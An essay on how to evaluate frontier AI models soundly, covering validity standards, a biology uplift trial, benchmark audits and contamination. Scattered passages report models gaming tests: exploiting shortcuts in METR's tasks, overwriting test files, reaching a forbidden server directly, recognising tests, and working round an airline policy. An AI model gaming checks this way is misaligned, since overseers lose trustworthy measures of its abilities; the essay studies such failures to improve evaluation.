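# How to evaluate frontier AI models soundly, and how to let outsiders do it

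## What evaluations of frontier models are and who relies on them

An evaluation of an AI model is a test in which an evaluator gives the model a set of tasks under a fixed procedure and scores the results by stated rules. The evaluator then uses the scores to support a claim about the model, for example that it could help a novice break into a computer network or that it seldom deceives its users. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a small number of companies build them. Companies and governments use evaluations of these models to judge whether a model is safe to build on or release.

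The first evaluations of language models looked much like school exams, with a question, an answer and a mark, and many still do. But current models also work as agents, using tools over many steps and changing things in a computer system, so a test of an agent has more parts.

### The parts of an evaluation

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, names these parts and illustrates some of them with an agent that books flights. The *task* is a single problem with a defined starting point and a criterion of success, such as finding a customer a seat to Lisbon on Friday within the airline's rules. The *scaffold*, often called a harness, is the software that turns a language model into an agent. It passes the model's requests to tools such as a flight search, returns the results, and repeats the cycle until the job is done or the budget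 runs out. The evaluator also chooses the *model settings*: the model version, the amount of reasoning allowed, the randomness of the outputs, and whether the developer's safeguards are on.

One attempt at the task is a *run*. Outputs vary between runs, so evaluators run each task several times. Each run produces a *transcript*, the full record of the model's inputs, outputs and actions. The *grader* then scores the run. It may be a program, a person or another language model, which evaluators call a judge. In the booking example, a good grader checks whether the airline's database holds a reservation instead of relying on the agent's closing message that the flight is booked. If the reservation is there after eight runs out of ten, the *score* is 80 percent.

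That 80 percent measures the model and the scaffold together. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that a scaffold that keeps track of progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a long task that it never completes with simpler software. The score also depends on what the task's designer anticipated. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5, working on a flight-booking problem from the benchmark τ2-bench (a reusable set of test tasks), found a loophole in the airline's policy. The run counted as a failure under the test's rules, although Anthropic thinks the customer got a better solution. An airline might disagree. The run is evidence of the model's skill and, separately, of how it treats a rule that obstructs its task.

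### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A *capability* is something a model can do when its setup brings out its best performance. A *propensity* is how likely a model is to behave in a given way across a stated range of situations. For example, a locksmith can open most front doors but almost never opens one uninvited, so studying how often locksmiths enter uninvited would reveal little about their ability to open doors.

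In practice, people confuse capabilities with propensities, and both with test scores. Voudouris (2026) complains that technical reports make many claims about capabilities and propensities but leave the terms vague, and that writers routinely treat benchmark performance as if it were the capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes a stricter definition from philosophers, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at a task if it "tried", so failing a test does not show that the system lacks the capability.

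Cybench is a capability evaluation made up of multi-step "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The hardest exercises take human experts days. PropensityBench, from the data and evaluation company Scale AI, is a propensity evaluation. It places a model in scenarios where it could take a harmful action, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and its main score is the proportion of scenarios in which the model does so. The evaluators measure this once with no pressure on the model and again under heavy operational pressure.

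Capability tests and propensity tests call for opposite designs. A model that fails a Cybench exercise may lack the skill, but the prompt may also have been confusing, a tool may have been missing, or the budget may have run out. The evaluator therefore improves the prompt, adds tools and raises the budget, a process known as *elicitation*, and keeps the best result. One genuine success shows that the model can do the task, but however often it fails, a better setup might have worked. The same effort would ruin a propensity test, which should measure typical behaviour in situations like those the model will meet in use. Ordering the model to win by any means may well raise the rate of harmful actions, but the higher rate would then reflect the prompt rather than the model's typical behaviour. A network of government institutes has accepted the same division. *International consensus and open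 questions in AI evaluations*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says evaluators should test either best-case performance or performance under expected real-world use, depending on the objective.

Propensities are probably harder to measure than capabilities. A single propensity score depends on which situations the test's author included, as *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) observes, and it can accidentally reflect capability when the situations differ in difficulty. A model that never completes a harmful action may just be bad at it. Official and industry guidance has so far said little about measuring propensities. OpenAI's playbook says in a footnote that it does not try to settle how outsiders should evaluate them. *The case for evaluating model behaviors*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, gives one reason why propensities get less attention than capabilities: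 companies have strong incentives to measure capabilities, since accurate measurements help them build better models, but no comparable incentive to measure propensities.

### Who uses the results

Companies use evaluations to decide whether and how to release a model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing the risks of their models. If-then commitments are common in this area. They commit a company to a certain step, such as tightening security or pausing training, if a model reaches a certain capability threshold. According to *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a late September 2026 report by the American public broadcaster NPR, developers respond differently to the two kinds of result. When a model proves very capable at hacking or biology, the developer may make it decline certain requests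 from the general public. When a model lies or does things that nobody assigned to it, the developer may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release.

How an evaluation result should affect a company's decisions is often unclear. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which rates the companies from outside, finds that their frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority, so a company can have a score but no rule for acting on it.

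Government institutes run their own tests and advise on the results. The British and American institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The British institute has no regulation to enforce, so it can inform ministers of a bad result or use it to persuade a developer, but it cannot stop a release itself.

Regulators have more leverage, chiefly in the European Union. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them in order to identify and reduce "systemic" risks. Providers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which covers evaluations in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Code is voluntary, but regulators will presume that companies that follow it comply with the Act, which CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls a strong incentive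 to sign. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the chapter. Signatories report their evaluations to the Commission's AI Office, which must judge whether they have met their obligations.

Outside evaluators are people or organizations that test a model but are not part of the company that built it. They have to decide whether the evidence supports the company's claims, and they often bring specialist knowledge the company lacks, for instance of biology. OpenAI says that outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions, and Anthropic has begun to embed evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture.

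The public also relies on evaluations but sees the least of them. Businesses and individuals deciding whether to trust a model with their work, and citizens deciding what rules to ask for, rely mostly on the "system card" that a company publishes with a new model. NPR notes that these documents often include evaluation results but can give little detail about how the company reached them.

### Three standards of rigour

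The Code of Practice requires a company to complete a full risk assessment before it places a model on the market. The evaluations in that assessment must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Lighter checks during development are exempt from these three requirements.

*Internal validity* means that the results are accurate for the setting in which the evaluator ran the test, and that no faults in the method undermine them. Anthropic describes a simple failure of this kind, found in an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computer tasks. A task can require a script without specifying where to save it, while the grader looks in one particular place, so an agent can do the work correctly and still fail. Errors can also inflate results. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimates how long a task a model can complete at a given reliability, measured by the time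 the task takes a human. Its first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate was about 6 hours.

*External validity* means that the results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. Questionnaires modelled on human personality tests, which ask a model what it would do in some imagined situation, are a weak basis for such a claim. They yield a statement about conduct, and the same model may act otherwise once it has tools and a job to finish. A test can also fail on this count because something in it gives away that it is a test, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* warns: model behaviour may shift in response to such cues, and real use is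 unlikely to contain them. (The Code does not list construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it claims to measure, as a separate standard.)

*Reproducibility* means that others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A company's internal test is not reproducible if the company publishes the score but not the tasks or the software. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes this as ordinary practice, and adds that the numbers commentators cite side by side are rarely comparable because the methods behind them differ. Even results on a public benchmark may not be reproducible if the report omits the settings. For example, two commercial providers may serve materially different versions of the same model, so a second team that does not know which provider the first one used may get a different number. A company can meet the Code's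 standard without publishing its data and code if it releases them securely to the AI Office.

A test can meet one standard and fail another. The faulty Terminal-Bench task is reproducible, because anyone who repeated it would get the same result, but that result is wrong. The Code is much firmer about the standards than about how a company must prove it has met them. For example, it lists "large enough sample sizes" as one way to show internal validity but doesn't define how large is enough. This may be unavoidable in so young a field. When Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) proposed the same three standards, along with a fourth they called portability, they wrote that no standards yet existed for the quality of such evaluations.

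The Code sets two opposed requirements that a single test will seldom meet. Signatories have to match the elicitation skill of the people who might misuse the model, which means measuring its best performance, and they also have to match the conditions in which they expect customers to use it.

### How mature the methods are

In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder, issued a call for proposals on capability evaluation and expected grants to range from $200,000 to $5 million. The funder argued that experts differ widely on how capable AI systems will soon become, and that if-then commitments are attractive because people can agree on them without settling that dispute. But these commitments depend entirely on measuring capabilities, and the funder worried that the current approach to evaluation "isn't mature enough to play this role".

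The call gave three reasons. First, existing benchmarks for dangerous capabilities were too easy or covered too little, and models were outgrowing them. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 25 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems on which models had scored under 2 percent when it was released. The call therefore asked for tests that could "rule in" a risk, meaning that a high score would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm. Second, evaluators could measure what a model could do at the time but struggled to predict what it could do with better prompts, tools or further training. Third, outside evaluators already had trouble getting access to models, and stricter security was going to make that worse.

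Academic researchers reached a similar view in the same year. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) argues that a science needs testable theories and instruments that give consistent, general results. It also argues that the usual alternatives to benchmarks, such as case-by-case audits, fall well short of systematic assessment.

The government institutes have since agreed on a good deal, including that evaluators should state their objective beforehand and report uncertainty. But the guidance that their international network issued in July 2026 covers automated tests of models on existing benchmarks. It leaves out tests of agents, propensity evaluations and the interpretation of results, all of which matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to release a frontier model.

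Evaluators still had little confidence in their tests in September 2026. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variance. In July, former METR researcher Lawrence Chan had told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise them (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

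Funders and evaluators have an interest in saying that evaluation needs more work, since they pay for it or make their living from it. But according to NPR, AI companies, which have more interest in having their results believed, also think the science is far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. The critics still see value in the results they have. Mallen sees "pretty strong evidence" that current systems that game a task are not doing so to pursue a long-term goal beyond it. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce, who also chairs an industry group of evaluators, counts evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its systems.

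## Stating the claim and choosing what to measure

An evaluation should start from a decision. Suppose a company has to decide whether to release a model without special safeguards on biology questions, and it wants to rely on the claim that "this model does not materially help a novice carry out laboratory biology". Nobody can test that claim directly. An evaluator first has to name the quality in question (the *construct*), then say which observations would count as more or less of it (the *operational definition*), and then pick a test, making a further assumption at each step.

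| Step | In the biology example | What the evaluator assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Release the model without extra safeguards | Help to novices is the danger that matters here |
| Claim | The model does not materially help a novice carry out laboratory biology | Someone has said how much help is "material" |
| Construct | Uplift: what a novice gains from the model beyond what ordinary tools already offer | Uplift is stable enough to measure once and rely on later |
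| Operational definition | Success on set laboratory tasks, with the model and with the internet alone | These tasks and people resemble the ones of concern |
| Test | A quiz, a written protocol task or a trial with people | The score rises and falls with uplift |

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) examines the usual argument that a model is safe because it failed a test of dangerous capabilities. Evaluators cannot ask a model to build a weapon, so they use a harmless *proxy task*. The argument works only if the evaluators have thought of every relevant route to harm, they have drawn out the model's full ability, and success at the proxy is *necessary* for success at the dangerous task. If a model could do the dangerous task another way, failing the proxy proves little. Claims about future models need further assumptions, for example that a weaker ability will appear before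 the dangerous one, early enough for evaluators to detect it as a warning.

The two researchers think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, since evaluators can learn what malicious people know. They currently see no way to justify them for models acting on their own, which might find methods that no human has considered. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend their assumptions, and to halt development where the defence is inadequate. If regulators adopted this rule today, it would probably stop much frontier work. But developers can write down their assumptions without accepting the rest of the proposal, so readers can see which ones to dispute.

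In its guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly advises evaluators to record whether each benchmark measures the construct directly, is only conceptually related to it, or predicts an outcome of interest. The Network also warns that choosing automatic grading pushes evaluators towards constructs that a machine can score easily.

### How benchmark authors handle these steps

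Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 academic benchmarks for construct validity. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a small language model, GPT-4o mini, cut those to 522. A team of 29 experts then kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each paper, one reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about its phenomenon, tasks, scoring and claims, and a second sorted the answers into standard categories. On 46 papers that the team reviewed twice, agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so small differences between the percentages mean little.

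Most papers (78.2 percent) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Slightly more than half (53.4 percent) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured its target, and only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. More than a quarter took some or all of their items from whatever was readily available, which can bias a test. For example, AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict performance on larger numbers.

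The team turned its findings into a checklist of eight parts. Authors should:

- define the phenomenon, its scope and its components;
- keep other demands, such as a strict output format, from affecting the score;
- sample tasks that represent the whole range;
- report the weaknesses of any dataset they reuse;
- check for contamination and hold some items back;
- use statistics to compare models;
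- analyse the errors that models make;
- argue explicitly that the test measures what it claims to measure.

The review applies the checklist to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems. The benchmark's developers wrote the problems from scratch and gave their own model a calculator because arithmetic slips could obscure its reasoning. They did not analyse errors or hold any problems back, and later researchers found that scores dropped significantly on new problems of the same kind, which suggests contamination. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. They are less comfortable when people cite the same score as a measure of "logical reasoning", which is a different claim.

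The review leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, some of which directly inform release decisions. The team also counted good practices without testing whether benchmarks that follow them predict anything better.

### Putting a number on construct validity

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) tries to measure construct validity statistically. It starts from a rule in psychology. If two tests measure mathematical skill, models that do well on one should do well on the other, and the two sets of scores should correlate more closely with each other than with scores on a history quiz.

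Psychologists check this with a latent factor model, x = Lf + e. Here x is the list of a language model's test scores, f is its level on a few abilities that nobody can observe directly, L holds the weights that tie each test to each ability, and e is the error specific to each test. Bigger language models do better at nearly everything, so the analysis may find a general ability that is little more than size. Kearns therefore lets the abilities depend on the logarithm of the number of parameters. He also transforms the scores so that they follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises, instead of a straight line.

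Kearns fitted his version of the factor model to 4,395 openly available models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of multiple-choice puzzles such as spotting sarcasm or tracking shuffled objects. In the ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance that the subtasks share, and models' scores on it rose with size. In Kearns's version, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent. He reads this as evidence that the single general factor was a stand-in for size. However, a version with the S-shaped transformation and no information about size split the variance almost identically (41, 37 and 14 percent), so the transformation seems to explain most of the difference from the ordinary model.

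Kearns also hid each subtask in turn, estimated the abilities from the other 18, and used them to predict the highest scores on the hidden one. His average squared error was 1.156, against 1.473 for a rival method that builds on scaling laws (formulas that predict performance from model size). His method did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70 percent of the average gap comes from a single subtask. So the thesis's claim of better prediction is weak. Kearns acknowledges that the puzzles are contrived and have no bearing on safety. The procedure is still worth keeping because it tests a claim about an underlying ability in a way that the claim could fail.

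### Does an average measure a capability at all?

Even if a benchmark passed every check so far, its average score would not measure a capability, according to *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that capabilities and propensities are *dispositions*, properties defined by what a system would do under given conditions. A wine glass is fragile because it would break if struck hard enough, and we measure its fragility by finding the force at which it breaks. Counting how often glasses broke in one kitchen would not tell us that force.

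They write the quantity to measure as p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given features of the situation, π, and the system's own properties, θ. For a capability, the relevant features are demands, such as the number of steps in a problem. For a propensity, they are incentives, such as a sign that nobody is watching. The resulting curve shows how behaviour changes with the situation, which a single average over a fixed test set does not show.

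In their best illustration, someone with no theory of heat dips eight things into a cup of tea, including tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and a hand, and notes which of them react. Five do, so the tea has a temperature of "62.5 percent". Hotter tea would score higher, but the figure depends on which eight objects the person happened to use, and it gives no basis for judging anything hotter than the tea already tested. They say a mathematics score of 62.5 percent has the same defects.

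They propose four steps:

1. Say exactly which system is under test, for example the bare model or the product with its filters.
2. Hypothesise which features of the situation cause the behaviour to change.
3. Measure those features without looking at how models perform.
4. Vary them systematically and record how often the behaviour occurs.

An evaluator testing arithmetic might vary the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying, and report the most steps a model can handle reliably.

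Voudouris and colleagues are also dissatisfied with item response theory, a more sophisticated method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the probability of success is exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b)), where θ is now a single number for the system's ability and b is the item's difficulty. Evaluators usually estimate both numbers from the same table of successes and failures. A "difficult" item is then just one that many systems failed, for whatever reason, and adding stronger systems to the table can change the estimates for every system. Voudouris and colleagues do not object to the method when an independent theory explains what makes an item hard.

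Averages are still useful. Suppose a firm wants to know how many of next month's customer queries a model will resolve. It can run the model on a random sample of last month's queries and take the average. Voudouris and colleagues accept that an average over a representative sample converges on the expected success rate for tasks of that kind, which is what the firm needs. The firm doesn't need a theory of what makes a query hard. This is an advantage, because they admit that no mature theory exists for language models and that their arithmetic example is a toy. Scores on different tests also tend to move together. In Kearns's data the average correlation between subtasks was 0.64, and 0.48 after he allowed for model size, so an average over many tests carries some information about tasks outside it and smooths out the quirks of individual tests. A fixed test set is also cheap to run and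 easy for others to repeat. And a number can be useful for prediction without being a proper measurement, as the tea score would be for someone deciding whether to take a sip.

This defence works when evaluators can sample the tasks they care about, but only 17.1 percent of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used random sampling even in part. For the biology claim, evaluators cannot draw a random sample of attempts to make a dangerous virus. The outcome of such an attempt also depends on the person using the model.

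### The novice in the laboratory

A knowledge quiz is the easiest way to test the biology claim. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note that frontier models already outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting. A very poor score would support the claim, provided that a model without this knowledge could not help a novice. A high score would leave the claim unresolved, because experts write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong.

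In a protocol task, the evaluator asks the model, or a novice using it, to plan a procedure, choose materials or find a mistake in the instructions. This is closer to lab work than a quiz on general facts, and could reveal errors the quiz would miss. But a written plan does not show whether the person following it can keep cells free of contamination or judge by eye whether they are healthy.

Hong and colleagues therefore ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions and no technical help from staff. They received goals without instructions and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The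 models ran without the safety classifiers that might have blocked some answers. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The primary endpoint was success at three tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type that researchers use to deliver genes. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

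These numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion. The team had planned for success rates of 40.4 percent with models and 18.8 percent without. At the rates it saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. So the researchers pooled the evidence from all five tasks, which also included pipetting and measuring RNA. They estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. But they chose this analysis after the trial, and five tasks are few to generalize from. Other results also suggest that models helped, though. People with models did better at growing cells (68.8 against 55.3 percent, just short of statistical significance), and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, a larger share of them completed the step.

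Whether the trial supports the claim that models do not materially help depends on what "materially" means. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that a non-significant difference is no evidence of safety. They recommend an *equivalence test*, in which researchers state beforehand the smallest effect that would worry them (their example is a fivefold increase) and then check whether the data rule it out. Hong and colleagues' intervals exclude a fivefold increase but not a doubling, so a company that worries about a doubling cannot cite the trial to support its claim. The company should choose its threshold before it sees the results.

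The trial covers separate laboratory tasks and leaves out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one project. It also can't show what a skilled or well-organised group could do. Voudouris and colleagues object to uplift studies in general because, they argue, the results depend on the participants' skills, motivation and teamwork at least as much as on the model. Random assignment makes the comparison between the two groups fair, but the result still applies to people like the participants, who were mostly undergraduates with four hours of training in using language models. Two in five participants with access to models never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

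The age of the models is another limitation, and probably the most serious one for a decision made today. Participants started with systems such as OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to those systems, not to current ones. Some obstacles may remain even with better models, since much of the work is manual and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Others look easier to remove. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and Hong and colleagues point to newer biology-specific systems that make far fewer such errors. If someone repeated the trial now, I would expect results on that task to change first.

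### Do scores forecast what happens outside the test?

A company cannot run an eight-week laboratory trial for every release, so evaluators need to know whether cheaper tests have *predictive validity*, meaning that their scores predict the results of such trials. Vaccaro and colleagues propose fitting a regression to trials of older models, then using it to predict a new model's uplift from its scores on several public benchmarks. Evaluators would then keep new trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeds a set limit.

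The data for this hardly exist. Such a regression needs an uplift figure for each of many models. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial could switch freely between three companies' models, so it produced one figure for the whole pool. Future trials could assign each person to a single model, either an old one or a new one, and give the same models the quizzes and protocol tasks. That would show whether the higher-scoring model is also more useful in the laboratory. These trials would need larger pilots to set realistic success rates, and they should record intermediate steps, because final success may again be too rare to tell models apart.

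Proxy tasks need the same check. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing tasks along several dimensions, measuring their similarity, and trusting a proxy only after it has predicted results on similar tasks. Their example of strong prediction is a proxy that explains more than 25 percent of the variation in new data, which could leave almost three-quarters unexplained. That seems lenient for a decision about biological weapons. Researchers can run the check on pairs of harmless procedures, but they will still have to assume that the result carries over to dangerous ones, and defend that assumption.

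Researchers could also register forecasts before each trial. In a study that accompanied Hong and colleagues' trial, biology experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) predicted that 27 percent of the people with models and 12 percent of those without would complete the main sequence. Both forecasts were far too high. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody yet has a track record of predicting what future models can do. Researchers could start to build one by making forecasts from benchmark scores and publishing them before the laboratory results come in.

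## Building tasks and checking the graders

After choosing an ability to measure, an evaluator needs tasks that require it and a grader that detects success. Evaluators can write these themselves or adopt an existing benchmark. Adopting one takes less work, but audits in 2026 found serious faults in three well-known benchmarks. Experts had already checked every problem in two of them.

### Checking a set of tasks

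A test of whether an agent can handle an airline's customer requests should cover the whole job, including new bookings, changes, refunds and requests that the airline's rules forbid. The tasks should also range in difficulty, because a task that every model passes, or every model fails, reveals no difference between models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators who adopt a benchmark to read its items themselves where possible, and to prefer varied items, since a quirk that many items share can distort the score. For comparing a model with people, it also recommends a *human baseline*, the score that people get on the same tasks. Without a baseline, it is hard to say whether a score of 10 percent is good or poor.

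Each task then needs a *reference solution*, a worked answer that the evaluator knows is correct. For an agent, this can be a script that performs the right steps. Running the script and grading its result shows that the task is possible and that the grader accepts at least one correct result. It doesn't show that the instructions are sufficient, because the script's author knows what the grader checks for. So someone who hasn't seen the solution should attempt the task from the instructions alone.

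The evaluator should also run agents that ought to fail, such as one that does nothing or one that lists every possible answer. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of such a test on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. In its airline section, 38 percent of the requests are impossible by design, such as changing a ticket that allows no changes. The grader counted these as successes if the booking database stayed the same, so an agent that returned empty replies passed all of them and scored 38 percent. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35 percent. A better grader would also require the agent to tell the customer that the change is not allowed.

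Zhu and colleagues turned such lessons into a checklist for agent benchmarks, based on two conditions. *Task validity* requires that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. *Outcome validity* requires that the grader reports success if and only if the agent has completed the task. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks as they stood in 2025. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. They then measured the effect of some of these faults, and of another in CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark they used as a case study.

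| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline tasks) | An agent that does nothing passes the impossible requests | 38 percent for no work |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the files that hold the tests | 100 percent possible with no task solved |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests vary the numbers in the data but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
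| WebArena (using websites) | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text, and a language-model judge accepts some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 percent too high |
| OSWorld (tasks in the Chrome browser) | Websites changed after the benchmark's release and broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on web software) | The grader looks for a command in a log without checking that the command ran | 32.5 points too high |

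The τ-bench and SWE-Lancer figures show what a trivial or cheating agent could score, and most real agents at the time probably gained much less from these flaws. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures come from re-examining what actual systems had produced, so they are better evidence that published scores were wrong.

Trial runs exposed a second fault in CVE-Bench. In one type of attack, agents had to make a website contact a forbidden server. They succeeded so consistently that the team became suspicious and found that agents could contact the server themselves, because it was on the same internal network. Success rates fell by 10 percent after the team closed this route. In other benchmarks too, if agents fail easy tasks or pass only the hard ones, the tasks are probably at fault.

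### Audits of SWE-bench and FrontierMath

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the code from before developers fixed it, and has to write its own fix. The fix counts if it passes hidden tests, which are small programs that check how the code behaves. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems.

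In February 2026 OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported a new audit. It covered the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team re-checked any fault they found. They judged that at least 59.4 percent of the 138 had serious faults:

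- In 35.5 percent, the tests demanded a particular implementation. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned, so correct fixes without that function failed.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things that the description didn't ask for. One problem described a single bug, while its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1 percent had miscellaneous faults.

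These faults lower scores because they make the grader reject correct work. About 82 problems, or 16 percent of the full set, are faulty, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 84 percent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent. The tests may therefore have caused part of the apparent slowdown in progress on this benchmark.

The audit was very unlikely to find faults that raise scores, because OpenAI selected problems that o3 tended to fail, and tests that are too weak show up among the problems that models pass. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed 5.2 percent of the Verified problems with incorrect fixes. Repairing only the failed tasks raises scores and leaves the undeserved passes in place, so an audit should also include a random sample of successes.

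OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It later audited that benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the 731 public tasks, along with models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 as possibly faulty. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of these broken (27.4 percent of the public tasks). Software engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249 (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

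In SWE-bench Pro, overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions cause correct work to fail, while tests that check too little allow incomplete work to pass. Tests that check too little were the problem the engineers chose most often for 9.4 percent of the tasks. The best models had scored 80.3 percent. If every broken task were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be about 73 percent, even using the lower count of broken tasks, so models must have passed some of them. This could be because the tests were weak or because the models guessed or remembered the missing requirements.

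The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath had similar trouble. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). In June, after human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) put the share with errors at 42 percent. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

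*The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that scores on the corrected version of FrontierMath are higher "across the board", while the ranking of models is similar. That makes sense if the errors lowered every model's score by roughly the same amount. The errors would have made little difference to someone using the benchmark to choose the best model. But a company that had committed to act when a model reached a certain level might have acted too late, because the benchmark understated how capable all the models were.

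AI-assisted review makes audits like these much cheaper, and OpenAI expects it to be increasingly useful. But in both the SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath audits, it produced a lower count than human reviewers did, so it works better as a first pass than as a replacement for human review.

### Contamination

A sound task can still give a misleading score if the model has already seen the answer. *Contamination* is the presence of test material, or close copies of it, in a model's training data. It usually raises scores. SWE-bench Verified is especially prone to contamination because its problems and their solutions come from public code that many developers train on.

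OpenAI first noticed signs of this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Contamination and faulty tests therefore make each other worse, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test with an unstated requirement, while a model that has only the description fails it.

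One way to detect contamination is to write new problems of the same kind and see whether scores drop, as researchers did with the math benchmark GSM8K. This directly measures how much contamination raises scores, but only if the new problems are equally hard. OpenAI instead tried to get models to recite the answers. For each SWE-bench Verified problem, it gave GPT-5 the description, solution and tests, and let it question three other models over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed about the problem. When the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

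All three models could reproduce details of some problems. Given only a problem's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the description and the exact solution, down to the line numbers. It could hardly have done this without having seen them before. The GPT-5.2 example is weaker because the model received a hint that nearly describes the fix, saying that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. But GPT-5.2 also recalled a check for a missing password, which the hint didn't mention.

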